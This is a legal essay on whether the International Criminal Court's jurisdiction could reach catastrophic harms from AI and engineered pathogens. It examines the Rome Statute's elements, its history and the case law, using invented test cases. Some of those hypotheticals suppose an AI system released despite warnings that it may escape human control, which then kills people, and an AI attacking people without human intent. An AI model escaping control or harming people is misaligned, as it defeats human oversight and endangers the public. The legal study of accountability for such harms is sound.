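# Extending the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction to catastrophic harms from AI and biotechnology

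## The International Criminal Court and the crimes it can try

The International Criminal Court is a permanent court in The Hague that tries people for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and the crime of aggression. States adopted its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, in Rome on 17 July 1998, and it came into force on 1 July 2002. The preamble shows that the drafters were thinking of the atrocities of the twentieth century, not engineered pandemics or advanced AI. Lawyers and philosophers have since asked whether the Court could try someone who causes a catastrophe with AI or biotechnology, or who knowingly risks one. The answer depends largely on the exact wording of the treaty, and some have proposed new crimes to cover such cases.

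The Court has eighteen judges, who sit in pre-trial, trial and appeals divisions. The Prosecutor's Office, a separate organ, investigates and brings cases. States that have joined the Rome Statute, called States Parties, meet at least once a year in the Assembly of States Parties, which elects the judges and the prosecutor, approves the budget and adopts amendments to the treaty. A convicted person faces up to 30 years in prison, or life in exceptional circumstances. The Court has no police force. It relies on governments to arrest and hand over suspects, freeze assets and hold prisoners, according to *The crimes*, an official overview by the Court.

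The International Criminal Court is small for the size of its task. According to Stephanie van den Berg's *Explainer-What is the International Criminal Court?* (2026), it has a budget of about €196 million for 2026 and has had 34 cases and issued 68 arrest warrants since it opened.

Article 25 of the treaty gives the Court jurisdiction only over "natural persons", meaning human beings rather than companies or other legal bodies (International Criminal Court, 2021). The Court can therefore try a minister, a chief executive or the head of a laboratory, but not a government, a biotechnology company or an AI system. Defendants must have been at least 18 at the time of the alleged crime. Article 27 allows even a sitting head of state to be prosecuted. The International Court of Justice, also in The Hague, handles disputes between states.

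### Who belongs to the Court

In early December 2026 the Court had 125 States Parties, but seven were withdrawing: Burkina Faso, Mali, Niger, Chad, Venezuela, Nauru and Tajikistan (Reuters, *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push*, 2026). Withdrawal takes effect a year after formal notice, so all seven were still members. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced their withdrawal in September 2025 and, according to Amnesty International (2026), filed their notices between 18 and 24 June 2026. The other four followed after the United States began a campaign in July 2026 to persuade members to leave. If all seven leave and no state joins, the Court will have 118 members.

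Before this wave, only two countries had left, Burundi in 2017 and the Philippines in 2019. Hungary announced its exit in 2025, but then elected a new government and revoked its notice on 29 May 2026, before the withdrawal took effect, according to The African Mirror's *Hungary reverses ICC exit, avoiding historic break with international court*. Ukraine, the newest member, joined in January 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Role of the International Criminal Court (ICC)* lists the best-known non-members: the United States, China, Russia, India and Israel.

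A state that leaves the Court stays bound by obligations that arose while it was a member, as Human Rights Watch notes in *Sahel countries withdrawal from ICC betrays victims* (2026). President Rodrigo Duterte withdrew the Philippines while the Court was looking into killings in the government's war on drugs, but the investigation continued. Quell (2026), in *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving*, reported that Duterte was in the Court's detention centre, awaiting trial for crimes against humanity. Likewise, a member state could not shield those responsible for a laboratory disaster by withdrawing afterwards.

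### The four crimes

Article 6 defines genocide as any of five acts committed with intent to destroy all or part of a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, as such. The acts are killing members of the group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, imposing living conditions meant to destroy the group, preventing births within it and forcibly transferring its children to another group. Killing on any scale falls outside the definition if the killer does not intend to destroy all or part of such a group.

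Article 7 lists eleven kinds of act, including murder, extermination, torture and persecution, that are crimes against humanity when a person commits them as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians and knows about the attack. The attack must involve many such acts and must follow or further the policy of a state or an organisation. The last kind is an open-ended category of "other inhumane acts" of a similar character that intentionally cause great suffering or serious injury.

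Article 8 defines war crimes as serious breaches of the law of armed conflict, such as the wilful killing of prisoners, deliberate attacks on civilians and hostage-taking. They can be committed only in connection with an armed conflict, whether between states or within one.

Article 8 *bis* defines aggression as a state's use of armed force against another state's sovereignty, territorial integrity or independence. Only someone in a position to control or direct a state's political or military action can be prosecuted for it. The States Parties agreed on the definition in 2010, and the Court has had jurisdiction over the crime since 17 July 2018.

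Crimes against humanity are the most relevant category for catastrophes from biotechnology or AI, although Article 7, which defines them, sets demanding conditions. War crimes, aggression and genocide fit poorly when a private group or a careless company releases a pathogen in peacetime, because there is no armed conflict or invading army and the victims may come from every nation and religion.

### What a case must get through

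The Court can convict someone only if the case meets each of several legal requirements.

The conduct must first be one of the four crimes listed in Article 5. The list includes no general offence of mass killing and no endangerment offence, which is a crime committed by creating a danger, whether or not harm follows. The crime also has a mental element. Unless a definition provides otherwise, Article 30 requires intent and knowledge, meaning that the accused must have meant to cause the harm or been aware that it would occur "in the ordinary course of events". On its face, this excludes recklessness, which is knowingly taking an unjustified risk of a harm that one neither aims to cause nor regards as certain.

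Under Article 11, the Court can deal only with crimes committed after 1 July 2002. For a state that joined later, it can deal only with crimes committed after the treaty took effect for that state, unless the state accepted an earlier start by a special declaration. Article 24 applies the same limit to the responsibility of individuals, and if the law changes before the final judgment, the accused gets the benefit of whichever version is more favourable. The 2002 cut-off hardly matters for engineered pathogens and AI, but any new crime would likewise cover only conduct after it took effect. If states made reckless release a crime in 2030, the Court could never try anyone for a release in 2028.

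Under Article 12, the conduct must also have taken place on the territory of a State Party, or the accused must be a national of one. A state outside the treaty can also accept the Court's jurisdiction for a particular situation, as Ukraine did for years before it joined. When the Court has jurisdiction on one of these grounds, a State Party can refer the situation to the prosecutor, or the prosecutor can start an investigation without a referral if the pre-trial judges give permission.

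The link is not required when the United Nations Security Council refers a situation to the Court. Under Article 13, the Council can refer any situation, including one wholly inside a non-party state, as it did for Darfur in Sudan and for Libya. But the United States, China and Russia, which are not members of the Court, can each veto a referral. The Council can also halt an investigation for twelve months at a time under Article 16. The rules for aggression are tighter, because without a referral the Court has no jurisdiction over aggression committed by a non-party state's nationals or on its territory.

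Even where the Court has jurisdiction, it must often defer to national courts under the rule of complementarity, which lets it act only where they are unwilling or unable to do so. Article 17 makes a case inadmissible if a state with jurisdiction is genuinely investigating or prosecuting it, has investigated and honestly decided against charges, or has already held a proper trial. "Unwilling" covers sham proceedings that shield the suspect, unjustified delay and a lack of independence. "Unable" covers the total or substantial collapse of a country's courts, or their unavailability. The drafters presumably had civil war in mind, but a severe enough epidemic could have the same effect. The Court need not defer if no state has opened a case.

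Article 17 also requires a case to be of sufficient gravity, but does not say how judges should measure gravity. An event with a very large number of deaths should easily meet this requirement, but it is harder to judge whether a danger that has not yet hurt anyone would.

Article 22 sets out the legality principle, under which no one is guilty of conduct that was not a crime within the Court's jurisdiction when it took place. Judges must construe the definitions of crimes strictly, may not extend them "by analogy", and must resolve any ambiguity in favor of the accused. If a prosecutor argued that releasing a dangerously untested AI system should count as extermination because it is morally as bad, the judges would have to acquit unless the conduct met the definition as written, even if they agreed with the moral argument. Article 22 limits only this Court, so the same act could still be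 criminal under international law elsewhere.

### Three test cases

These rules are easier to judge against particular facts. The three cases below are invented, and each strains the treaty at a different point.

In the *deliberate release*, a private group of a few dozen people wants to kill as many others as it can. It has leaders, money and a plan, but no government backing, and no war is under way. Its members spread an engineered pathogen in several cities of a State Party, killing hundreds of thousands of people. The territorial link and the intent to kill are both present, and the obvious charges are murder and extermination. The difficulty seems to lie in the list of crimes, especially the contextual elements of crimes against humanity, which are the conditions about the wider attack that turn an ordinary murder into an international crime. A few dozen people may not count as an "organisation"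 with a policy. Genocide also looks hard to charge, since people who want everyone dead have not obviously singled out a national, ethnical, racial or religious group. The state may also want to try the killers itself, and if its courts still work, the Court has to let it.

In the *reckless release*, a biotechnology firm works on a dangerous pathogen, and its safety staff report in writing, more than once, that the containment is failing. The managers read the reports but decide that the risk is acceptable and carry on, because stopping would lose them a contract. The pathogen escapes and hundreds of thousands die. In the AI version, a firm releases a system after its testers have warned that it may escape human control, and the system causes deaths on the same scale. Nobody at either firm wanted anyone to die or thought it certain that people would. A prosecution would again probably fail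 at the list of crimes, but this time on the mental element, because Article 30 requires more than awareness of a risk. It is also odd to describe an accident, even a disgraceful one, as an attack "directed against" civilians.

In the *dangerous development* case, no harm has occurred. A firm's leaders are building an AI system that they believe has perhaps a one in ten chance of ending humanity. They have told colleagues this, and they keep building. A firm engineering a pathogen with the same potential would raise the same question. The case seems to fail at the first step, because the list contains no crime of creating a danger. The rule on attempts does not obviously help. Article 25 punishes someone who takes a substantial step towards committing a listed crime but fails for reasons outside their control, whereas these leaders are not trying to commit any crime and hope that nothing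 goes wrong. If the firm, its staff and its computers are all in the United States or China, there is also no link to a State Party.

### What "extending jurisdiction" can mean

People who call for the Court to cover new technologies may be asking for quite different things.

One is to read the existing crimes broadly. The Prosecutor's Office took a similar approach on 3 December 2025, when it issued a policy on crimes committed through computers and networks. The American Society of International Law described it as the first major policy response by an international prosecuting authority to the effect of new technologies on its work. The policy explains how the four crimes can involve digital conduct. Digital Watch's *International Criminal Court (ICC) issues policy on cyber-enabled crimes* notes that it does not extend the Court's jurisdiction. Just Security's *Securing Justice for Cyber-Enabled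 International Crimes* concludes more broadly that the Rome Statute is technology-neutral. That seems right as far as it goes. The definition of murder does not depend on the weapon, so it can cover killing hospital patients by cutting off the power through a hacked network.

Al Manassa's *Nuremberg on the cloud* (2026), an opinion piece by a former colleague of the jurist Cherif Bassiouni, goes much further. It argues that every crime against humanity in Article 7 could now be committed by digital means. It also treats any group with the technical capacity for repeated, systematic criminal operations as a possible "organisation", and counts employees of AI developers among the potential defendants. The first claim mostly holds up, but the second stretches the term "organisation", which is hard to reconcile with Article 22's requirement that definitions of crimes be strictly construed. A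 prosecutor's policy cannot settle the point either, since Article 21 requires judges to apply the Statute, the Elements of Crimes and the Court's procedural rules, and does not list policies of the Prosecutor's Office. The Elements of Crimes, a companion document that helps judges interpret the definitions, can be changed by a two-thirds vote of the Assembly's members but must stay consistent with the Statute. A broad reading might therefore help with the deliberate release, which meets most of the requirements, but would help much less with a danger that has harmed nobody.

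A second way to extend the Court's jurisdiction is to amend the treaty to add a crime, as the States Parties did for aggression. Candidates include ecocide (causing a substantial likelihood of severe and either widespread or long-term environmental damage), omnicide (the intentional destruction of humanity) and postericide (intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about near human extinction). A new definition can set its own mental element, because the default in Article 30 applies only "unless otherwise provided". An amendment could therefore cover recklessness, or conduct that creates danger without causing harm, which no reading of the present text can easily do.

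The last kind concerns which people and places the Court can reach. More states could join, non-party states could accept jurisdiction case by case, or the Security Council could refer more situations. Recent pressure, however, has been to narrow the Court's jurisdiction. Reuters' *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (2026) describes American sanctions on the Court, due to take effect on 7 April 2027, in a dispute over whether it may try nationals of countries that never joined. In November 2026 the presidents of the United States, China and Russia called for an exemption for sitting heads of state. The Assembly met in early December and did not adopt American demands to limit the Court's power over political and military leaders.

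Expanding the list of crimes the court can try is separate from expanding the territory it covers. A new crime of reckless release would not by itself reach a firm whose staff, laboratories and victims were all in non-party states. If the United States joined, the court could try the leaders of American AI companies, but only for the same four crimes it can try now.

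## How international crimes were created and what the 1998 Rome conference left out

Governments have created new international crimes only a few times since 1945. Several other attempts failed, including some that closely resemble current proposals for AI and engineered pathogens.

### Nuremberg and the charge of retroactivity

On 8 August 1945 the United States, France, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a court to try the leaders of the defeated Axis powers in Europe. The *Charter of the International Military Tribunal* (1945), usually called the Nuremberg Charter, gave each government one judge. The court could try three crimes (Khan, 2023, *The Rome Statute at its 25th Anniversary*). Crimes against peace meant planning or waging a war of aggression. War crimes were violations of the laws and customs of war. Crimes against humanity included murder, extermination and enslavement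 of civilians, and persecution on political, racial or religious grounds. These acts counted only if they were connected to another crime in the Charter, so the court could not try most of what the Nazis did to German Jews before the war.

War crimes had a long history, but no international court had ever tried anyone for crimes against peace or crimes against humanity. The defence lawyers at Nuremberg objected at once in a joint motion, which the French history website PHDN reproduces. They suggested that the tribunal should do no more than establish the facts about acts that had not been punishable at the time, and that states could then write a new law for whoever started the next unjust war. Otto Stahmer, speaking for all the defendants, granted that the public wanted such people punished, but argued that this was "not yet existing international law". Robert Jackson, the chief American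 prosecutor, quoted those words in *Nuremberg in Retrospect* (1949).

The judges answered in their 1946 judgment, also on PHDN, that the rule against punishment without prior law is "in general a principle of justice" and does not limit what sovereign states may do. They reasoned that the rule protects people who could not have known better. Someone who attacks neighbouring countries in defiance of treaties must know that it is wrong, so it would be unjust to let the attacker go free. The judges also pointed to the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which Germany and dozens of other states had renounced war as an instrument of policy. The pact did not define a crime or set a penalty, but neither did the 1907 Hague rules on warfare, and courts had for years punished soldiers who broke those rules.

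This argument seems weakest for aggressive war, because a government can break a treaty without its ministers becoming criminals. The tribunal may have recognized this difficulty, since it sentenced nobody to death for aggression alone. Convictions for crimes against humanity were easier to justify, because murder and enslavement were already crimes under national laws. An American military tribunal that tried Nazi judges and prosecutors in 1947 extended the reasoning to crimes against humanity. In its judgment, held by the Mazal Library, it argued that a strict ban on retroactive rulings would "strangle that law at birth", because international law, like English common law, grew case by case.

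Killing a city's residents with a pathogen is murder everywhere, so nobody who did it could plausibly claim to be surprised by a prosecution. A firm that builds a dangerous AI system with every licence its government requires could much more plausibly claim that it thought its conduct was lawful. The International Criminal Court could not use the Nuremberg tribunal's answer against either defendant, because Article 22 of the Rome Statute binds it to the legality principle.

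Khan, a deputy prosecutor at the Court, also recalls the complaint that Nuremberg was selective, because the victors had committed crimes too and hardly anyone was held accountable for them. But the precedent lasted. The United Nations General Assembly endorsed the Nuremberg Charter's principles in December 1946, and the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, put them in writing in 1950. According to the UN's *Affirmation of the Principles of International Law*, the first principle, individual responsibility, rests on the tribunal's remark that crimes are committed "by men, not abstract entities".

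### Two crimes made by treaty

Raphael Lemkin, a Polish-Jewish lawyer, coined the word "genocide" in 1944. The General Assembly declared genocide a crime under international law in 1946 and adopted the Genocide Convention on 9 December 1948. The Nuremberg judges had been limited to crimes linked to war, but the convention made genocide a crime in peacetime too, including when a government commits it against its own people. It also covered conspiracy, incitement and attempt.

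Governments reached agreement on the Genocide Convention by defining genocide narrowly. The Soviet Union and several other governments had political groups removed from the list of protected groups, leaving the four kinds that the Rome Statute still protects. The convention also referred to an international court that did not yet exist. No international court convicted anyone of genocide until September 1998, when the UN tribunal for Rwanda convicted Jean-Paul Akayesu.

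The Apartheid Convention, which the General Assembly adopted on 30 November 1973, declared South Africa's system of racial rule a crime against humanity. The United States and Britain voted against it, and neither they nor the other major Western powers ever joined, but more than a hundred states did. Nobody stood trial for the crime while apartheid lasted, but in 1998 the Rome conference included it in its list of crimes against humanity. A crime can therefore enter international law over the objections of powerful states, though this one took 25 years to reach a court's statute and those states never had to accept the original treaty.

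### Ecocide and the draft codes

In 1973 Richard Falk, an international lawyer at Princeton, published a draft convention on ecocide, modeled on the Genocide Convention. He was responding to the Vietnam War, in which American aircraft had sprayed herbicides over large areas of forest and cropland. The draft listed acts committed with intent to disrupt or destroy a human ecosystem "in whole or in part", including the use of nuclear, bacteriological or chemical weapons, military use of defoliants, and attempts to change the weather as a weapon. Although the draft applied in peace as well as war, nearly all the acts it listed were military. States never adopted it. In 1976 they agreed on a treaty against using environmental modification as a weapon, but the treaty binds governments and created no international crime.

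The International Law Commission came closer to making peacetime environmental damage an international crime. It had been working on and off since the late 1940s on a code of crimes against "the peace and security of mankind". Its 1991 draft listed twelve crimes, including terrorism, drug trafficking and colonial domination. One article would have punished anyone who wilfully caused, or ordered, "widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment". By 1996 the commission had cut the list to five crimes and kept environmental damage only as a war crime.

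Several things seem to have led the Commission to drop the article. The Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed it, and in 1995 Doudou Thiam, the Commission member in charge of the code, cut the list to crimes on which governments were more likely to agree. Even sympathetic governments disagreed about what mental state the crime should require. Austria argued against requiring intent, because people who wreck the environment usually do so for profit, not because they want the damage. A working group then offered the Commission several ways to keep environmental damage in the code, but the Commission sent only the wartime version on for drafting. Christian Tomuschat, the German member who had written the group's paper, later explained the outcome by saying that many colleagues had nuclear weapons in mind. That is one participant's impression, but a ban on knowingly causing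 vast environmental damage would plainly raise questions about nuclear war.

*The International Crime of Ecocide* (Gray, 1996) proposed a crime of ecocide that did not require intent. Gray defined ecocide as wasteful damage that is serious, is either extensive or lasting, and has international consequences. People would be responsible for it if they acted wilfully, recklessly or even negligently. For example, it would be reckless to lend development money without regard for a known or foreseeable risk of destruction. This standard is close to what a crime of reckless release would need. But Gray was mainly concerned with breaches of duty by states, and claimed only that there was a basis for holding individuals responsible in future.

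### The bargaining at Rome

Trinidad and Tobago revived the project of a permanent court in 1989, when it asked the General Assembly for help against drug traffickers whom small countries could not handle alone. By the time delegations from 160 states met in Rome in June 1998, drug trafficking was a minor issue. It was grouped with terrorism and attacks on UN personnel as "treaty crimes", which separate treaties already required states to punish. At an early committee meeting, according to the United Nations record, the chair of the discussion asked whether there was enough support to include any of them.

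The conference included attacks on peacekeepers as a war crime. On 14 July, three days before the end, Barbados, Dominica, India, Jamaica, Sri Lanka, Trinidad and Tobago and Turkey made a last attempt to add terrorism and drug crimes. Their proposal, *Crimes of terrorism and drug crimes* (United Nations, 1998), would have put both on the Court's list at once and left the definitions to a later commission. The conference did almost exactly this for aggression, but not for terrorism or drug crimes. In Resolution E of the Final Act (United Nations, 1998), it regretted that delegates had found "no generally acceptable definition" and recommended that a future review conference look for one.

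Apart from the problem of definition, some delegations doubted that terrorism and drug crimes were as serious as genocide, or thought that existing treaties dealt with them well enough. According to the United Nations' *Statute of Court Adopted by Non-Recorded Vote of 120 in Favour* (1998), the American delegation refused to support even Resolution E because it thought the difficulty with these crimes was investigating them, which the Court would be poorly equipped to do.

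Nuclear weapons were left out in a different way. The final draft banned poison, poison gas and expanding bullets, but it named no weapon of mass destruction, because the compromise that omitted nuclear weapons also omitted biological ones. On the last day, India moved to add nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to the list of war crimes. Norway responded with a motion to take no action on the amendment, which passed by 114 votes to 16, with 20 abstentions. Another Norwegian motion blocked an American amendment by 113 votes to 17, with 25 abstentions. Philippe Kirsch, who chaired the committee, had called the draft "a very delicate balance", and most delegations evidently feared that one change would undo the whole agreement. The vote on India's amendment is therefore poor evidence of what they thought about nuclear weapons. Egypt and other Arab states, for example, accepted the package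 but regretted that it omitted them.

The Rome Statute makes it a war crime, in a war between states, to launch an attack knowing that the harm to civilians or the environment will be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. A nuclear strike on a city could meet that test, so India went too far when it concluded that the conference had decided that using nuclear weapons "is not a crime". The nuclear powers did avoid a rule against the weapon itself, under which a prosecutor would not have to prove that the harm was clearly excessive.

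### What happened when states tried again

States could propose amendments from July 2009, seven years after the treaty came into force, and they raised all three subjects again within months. According to the ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Bureau on the Review Conference* (2009), some delegations wanted the 2010 conference in Kampala to consider only proposals that came out of the Rome Statute, had already been discussed at length, had general support and "did not seek to extend the jurisdiction of the Court at this early stage", a condition no new crime could meet.

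Mexico proposed making it a war crime to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. The ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Working Group on the Review Conference* (2009) records the main legal objection, which was based on a 1996 advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice. That court had found the use of nuclear weapons generally unlawful but had left open whether it could be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence. Other delegations worried that the amendment would discourage new members. The Assembly's *Report on the Working Group on Amendments* (2011) shows that Mexico dropped the word "threat" that year and stressed that the change would bind only states that accepted it. Mexico was still presenting the proposal in 2024.

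The Netherlands wanted to list terrorism in the Rome Statute first and define it later, as the Rome conference had done with aggression. Delegations replied that aggression was a special case because a 1974 General Assembly definition already existed, and that two amendments would require two rounds of ratification. Supporters answered that more than a dozen treaties already defined particular terrorist acts, such as hijacking and bombing. Another objection was that a large enough terrorist attack might already be a crime against humanity. The ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Working Group on Amendments* (2014) no longer listed the Dutch text among live proposals, a list that excluded withdrawn ones.

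Trinidad and Tobago, now joined by Belize, again proposed adding drug trafficking, limited to cases threatening the peace, order and security of a state or region. Several delegations still regarded it as a national matter. Trinidad and Tobago replied in 2011 that Caribbean states had accepted the inclusion of genocide and crimes against humanity out of solidarity, and that it was time for others to consider the Caribbean's problems. The following year, nobody asked to discuss any of the pending amendments (ICC Assembly of States Parties, 2012). Trinidad and Tobago restated its case in 2015 and promised an expert presentation, but the *Report of the Working Group on Amendments* (ICC Assembly of States Parties, 2015) lists no further update that year. In 2024 it chose not to present the proposal (ICC Assembly of States Parties, *Report of the Working Group on Amendments*, 2024).

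The Kampala conference adopted a narrower proposal from Belgium, which extended the existing ban on poison, gas and expanding bullets in wars between states to cover civil wars too. A second Belgian proposal covered weapons banned by other treaties. Its first version would also have punished "military preparations to use chemical weapons", but Belgium removed those words after other states commented, on the ground that the Statute's rules on weapons dealt only with use.

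### How far the pattern goes

Nuremberg, the Genocide Convention and the Apartheid Convention all responded to acts that had already happened or were still going on. The perpetrators had acted deliberately, and the governments behind them were defeated or isolated. Powerful states either had little to fear from the new crime, narrowed its definition until they had less to fear, or stayed out of the treaty.

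The proposals that failed did so for more varied reasons. Several great powers relied on nuclear weapons as a central part of their defence. Governments had no agreed definition of terrorism, many thought drug trafficking too ordinary, and an argument about intent in peacetime environmental damage remained unresolved. These proposals mainly shared a procedural obstacle. Negotiators wanted near-consensus, so a moderately large group of doubters could stop a proposal without showing that it was wrong.

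The pattern is a fairly weak basis for prediction. It rests on only three successes, and terrorism was left out despite sharing most of their features (deliberate killing, real victims and near-universal condemnation). Aggression, which concerned the conduct of great powers and had a contested definition, was still included. Anyone forecasting from the pattern in 1998 would probably have got at least one of these two outcomes wrong.

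This history still helps show which arguments would come back. Opponents of a proposal aimed at deliberate release would reply, as they did to the Dutch, that a big enough attack may already be a crime against humanity. Reckless release looks more like the conduct covered by the environmental article of 1991, since the managers want profit and the deaths are a side effect. A catastrophe might change governments' minds, as the Second World War did, but any new crime would come too late to prosecute those who caused it.

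A crime of dangerous development has the least precedent. States have been willing to punish early steps towards an atrocity, such as planning a war of aggression or conspiring to commit genocide, but in those cases somebody intends the atrocity. Mexico and Belgium proposed amendments to the Rome Statute that reached further back from the harm. Mexico's covered threats to use nuclear weapons and Belgium's covered preparations for chemical warfare, but both countries later dropped those parts. Both proposals concerned weapons, whereas a crime of dangerous development would have to cover people who neither threaten anyone nor prepare an attack.

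## When a mass-casualty event counts as a crime against humanity

Opponents of the Dutch proposal on terrorism argued that a large enough attack might already be a crime against humanity. Whether an engineered pandemic would qualify depends less on the number of deaths than on who organised the killing and whom they meant to harm. Article 7 requires a "widespread or systematic attack directed against any civilian population", meaning a "course of conduct involving the multiple commission of acts" that follows or furthers the policy of a state or an organisation.

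Judges have interpreted these phrases mainly in three cases. The ICC (2010) allowed the prosecutor to investigate the violence that followed Kenya's December 2007 election. The ICC (2014) convicted Germain Katanga over a militia's attack on the Congolese village of Bogoro, and the ICC (2016) convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician, over crimes by his troops in the Central African Republic. Appeals judges acquitted Bemba in 2018 for reasons unrelated to the definition of an attack, so the trial judges' reading of Article 7 is still useful. Judges may follow earlier decisions but do not have to.

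### One release and many deaths

An attack need not be military. The Katanga judges described it as a campaign, an operation or a series of actions, as opposed to "a single isolated act". The Bemba judges read "multiple commission" as a numerical threshold requiring several or many of the acts listed in Article 7. Other acts do not count towards the threshold.

The requirement of multiple acts is harder to meet for a biological attack than for most massacres. In a massacre, many people shoot many others. With a contagious pathogen, one person can open one container once, and the disease spreads without further action. A defence lawyer could argue that this is one act with a million victims. The ICC's *Elements of Crimes* gives the argument some support, because it defines murder as killing "one or more persons", so a single act of murder can apparently cover many deaths. Months of growing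 and testing the pathogen would not help the prosecution, since neither activity is on the Rome Statute's list of acts that can constitute a crime against humanity.

The prosecution would probably still have the better argument. The Katanga judges accepted that a single event "may well constitute an attack" if it involves enough listed acts, and they treated the one-day assault on Bogoro as an attack. If each death counts as a separate killing, a release that kills a million people easily meets the threshold. The definition of extermination also covers conduct that in itself amounts to a mass killing, so the drafters seem to have accepted that one act can kill many people. But at Bogoro many fighters committed many separate crimes, and none of the three rulings deals with a single physical act. The prosecution would largely avoid this problem if a group released its pathogen in several cities.

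The attack must also be either widespread or systematic. "Widespread" refers to its scale and the number of victims, and "systematic" to organised violence that is unlikely to be random. The Kenya judges, borrowing from the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, said a widespread attack can be the "singular effect of an inhumane act of extraordinary magnitude". A release that killed hundreds of thousands would clearly qualify as widespread. Prosecutors would still need to show that the release was an attack in the first place, and the Katanga judges warned against confusing proof that there was an attack with proof that it was widespread.

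### Civilians as the target

Under all three rulings, civilians must be the primary target of the attack, not its incidental victims. Judges look at the attackers' methods, the number and status of the victims, and the nature of the crimes. The presence of some soldiers among the victims does not change the result, so a group that spreads a disease through a city is attacking civilians even if the local garrison also falls ill.

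The killers may not care who dies, which could have been a problem under the Kenya decision because it described the possible victims as groups distinguished by nationality, ethnicity or other features. The Bemba judges rejected any such limit because the treaty protects "any" civilian population. Their reading fits the text better. The rulings do exclude attacks on a few randomly chosen individuals, but people who release a pathogen in a city have chosen its population as their target, even though the pathogen kills more or less at random within it.

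An accident has no target, so a laboratory leak is not aimed at the people living nearby, even if it kills ten million of them. An AI system that a company releases to make money is not aimed at the people it kills either. An army that infects enemy soldiers, knowing that the disease will spread to civilians, is a harder case. It might be guilty of a war crime, but its lawyers could argue that the civilians were incidental victims and that Article 7 did not apply.

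### What counts as an organisation

The policy element separates crimes against humanity from killings by people acting on their own. According to the *Elements of Crimes*, the state or organisation must "actively promote or encourage" the attack. The Katanga judges held that a policy essentially means that the state or organisation intends to attack civilians. It need not be in writing, and it may develop as events unfold. Judges can infer it from preparations or from a repeated pattern of crimes. Some earlier decisions had equated a policy with a "regular pattern" of violence, a test that a group that attacked only once could never meet. The Katanga judges rejected this because every widespread attack would then also have to be systematic, although the treaty requires only one or the other.

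The treaty does not define "organisation", and Kenya was a hard case because no army or government had clearly ordered all the killing. Some of the violence was spontaneous, but local leaders, businessmen and politicians linked to the two main parties, along with members of the police, had planned or directed other attacks. Two of the three judges asked whether a group could "perform acts which infringe on basic human values", and did not treat its formal nature or level of organisation as decisive. Hansen (2011) called this a new threshold.

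The majority in the Kenya decision listed several things that judges could consider:

- whether the group has a hierarchy or a responsible command
- whether it has the means to carry out a widespread or systematic attack
- whether it controls territory
- whether crime against civilians is one of its main purposes
- whether it has expressed an intention to attack civilians, openly or implicitly
- whether it belongs to a larger group that meets some of these criteria

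None of these is essential. The majority also reasoned that the drafters would not have written "organizational" next to "State" if they had wanted to exclude private groups.

Judge Hans-Peter Kaul disagreed and, according to an ICC press release (2010), felt unable to authorise an investigation. He thought the policy had to come from a state or the leadership of a state-like organisation, because the law on crimes against humanity exists to protect the world from the extreme danger of such policies. A year later the majority summoned William Ruto and two other Kenyan suspects, and Kaul dissented again (*Dissenting Opinion by Judge Hans-Peter Kaul*, 2011). The Kenyan cases later collapsed, so no trial judgment tested the majority's definition on those facts.

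The Katanga judgment rejected Kaul's narrower reading and requires only that an organisation have enough resources and coordination to attack civilians. The judges noted that modern asymmetric warfare makes it quite possible for a private group to do this without resembling a state. They added that Kaul's reading would let some perpetrators of very serious crimes escape merely because their group had too little hierarchy.

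Later judges have mostly followed this approach. The Bemba judges quoted the Katanga test and saw no need to add to it, although Ozaki (2016) discussed the meaning of "organizational policy" in *Separate Opinion of Judge Kuniko Ozaki*. In 2021 the appeals judges upheld a finding that Bosco Ntaganda's Congolese militia had a policy of attacking civilians, as International Justice Monitor reported. The militia was a substantial armed force, so the ruling does not show how small an organisation can be and still qualify.

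The Katanga test can be criticised as nearly circular. Any group that carries out an attack has shown that it had the means to do so, so the word "organisation" adds little to the definition. Kaul's test avoids this problem, keeps ordinary criminal gangs out of an international court, and fits better with the rule that judges must construe definitions strictly. Its weakness is that it uses resemblance to a state as a proxy for dangerousness. That was reasonable when killing on a vast scale required an army or a bureaucracy, but it would be a poor proxy if a few dozen people could kill as many with a pathogen.

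### A terrorist cell, a company and a lone attacker

A cell of a few dozen people with leaders, money and a plan would probably count as an organisation under the Katanga test and almost certainly not under Kaul's. Some doubt remains because the judges were considering larger groups, and there would be more doubt about a cell of only three or four members.

A single person is not an organisation on either view. The Kenya decision quotes the International Law Commission, which explained that its 1996 definition excluded anyone who acts on a private criminal plan without encouragement from a government or group. A virologist who killed a million people while acting alone would therefore be guilty of murder under national law, but not of a crime against humanity at the International Criminal Court. The Yugoslavia tribunal dropped the policy requirement in 2002, but the Court cannot do the same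 because the requirement is written into its treaty.

A company meets the definition of an organisation more easily than a terrorist cell does, since it has managers, money, staff and a chain of command. Al Manassa was therefore right that people who work for AI developers could in principle be defendants. But a careless company has no policy of attacking anyone, because it merely accepts a risk and does not intend an attack. A firm that poisoned a city for profit would have the necessary policy, and its motive would not matter because the prosecution need not prove one.

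A prosecutor might argue that the managers had a policy of inaction because they read the safety warnings and did nothing, but the rule on such policies does not fit managers who hope that nothing will escape. The *Elements of Crimes* allows a policy to consist of a deliberate failure to act only in exceptional circumstances, and only if the failure is "consciously aimed at encouraging such attack". Judges cannot infer a policy from inaction alone. The rule seems to have been written for a government that stands back while a militia kills people.

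If an AI system attacked people without any human wanting it to, the policy element would also make it hard to find an attack within the meaning of Article 7, however deliberate the system's behaviour looked. The Bemba judges took their basic definition of an organisation, "an organized body of people with a particular purpose", from a dictionary. An AI system is not a body of people, and its developers would not have promoted the attack.

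### Knowing about the attack

The accused must know that their conduct is part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, or intend it to be. They need not know every feature of the attack or the details of the plan. A technician who grows a pathogen for a group meets this requirement if they know that the group means to infect several cities, even if they don't know which cities or when. A technician who believes the pathogen is for vaccine research does not.

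When the first member of a group releases the first sample, there is not yet a widespread attack to know about. The *Elements of Crimes* covers this case by making it enough that the accused intended to further an emerging attack. This intent is separate from the intent that each underlying crime requires, such as the intent to kill in murder.

### The acts on the list

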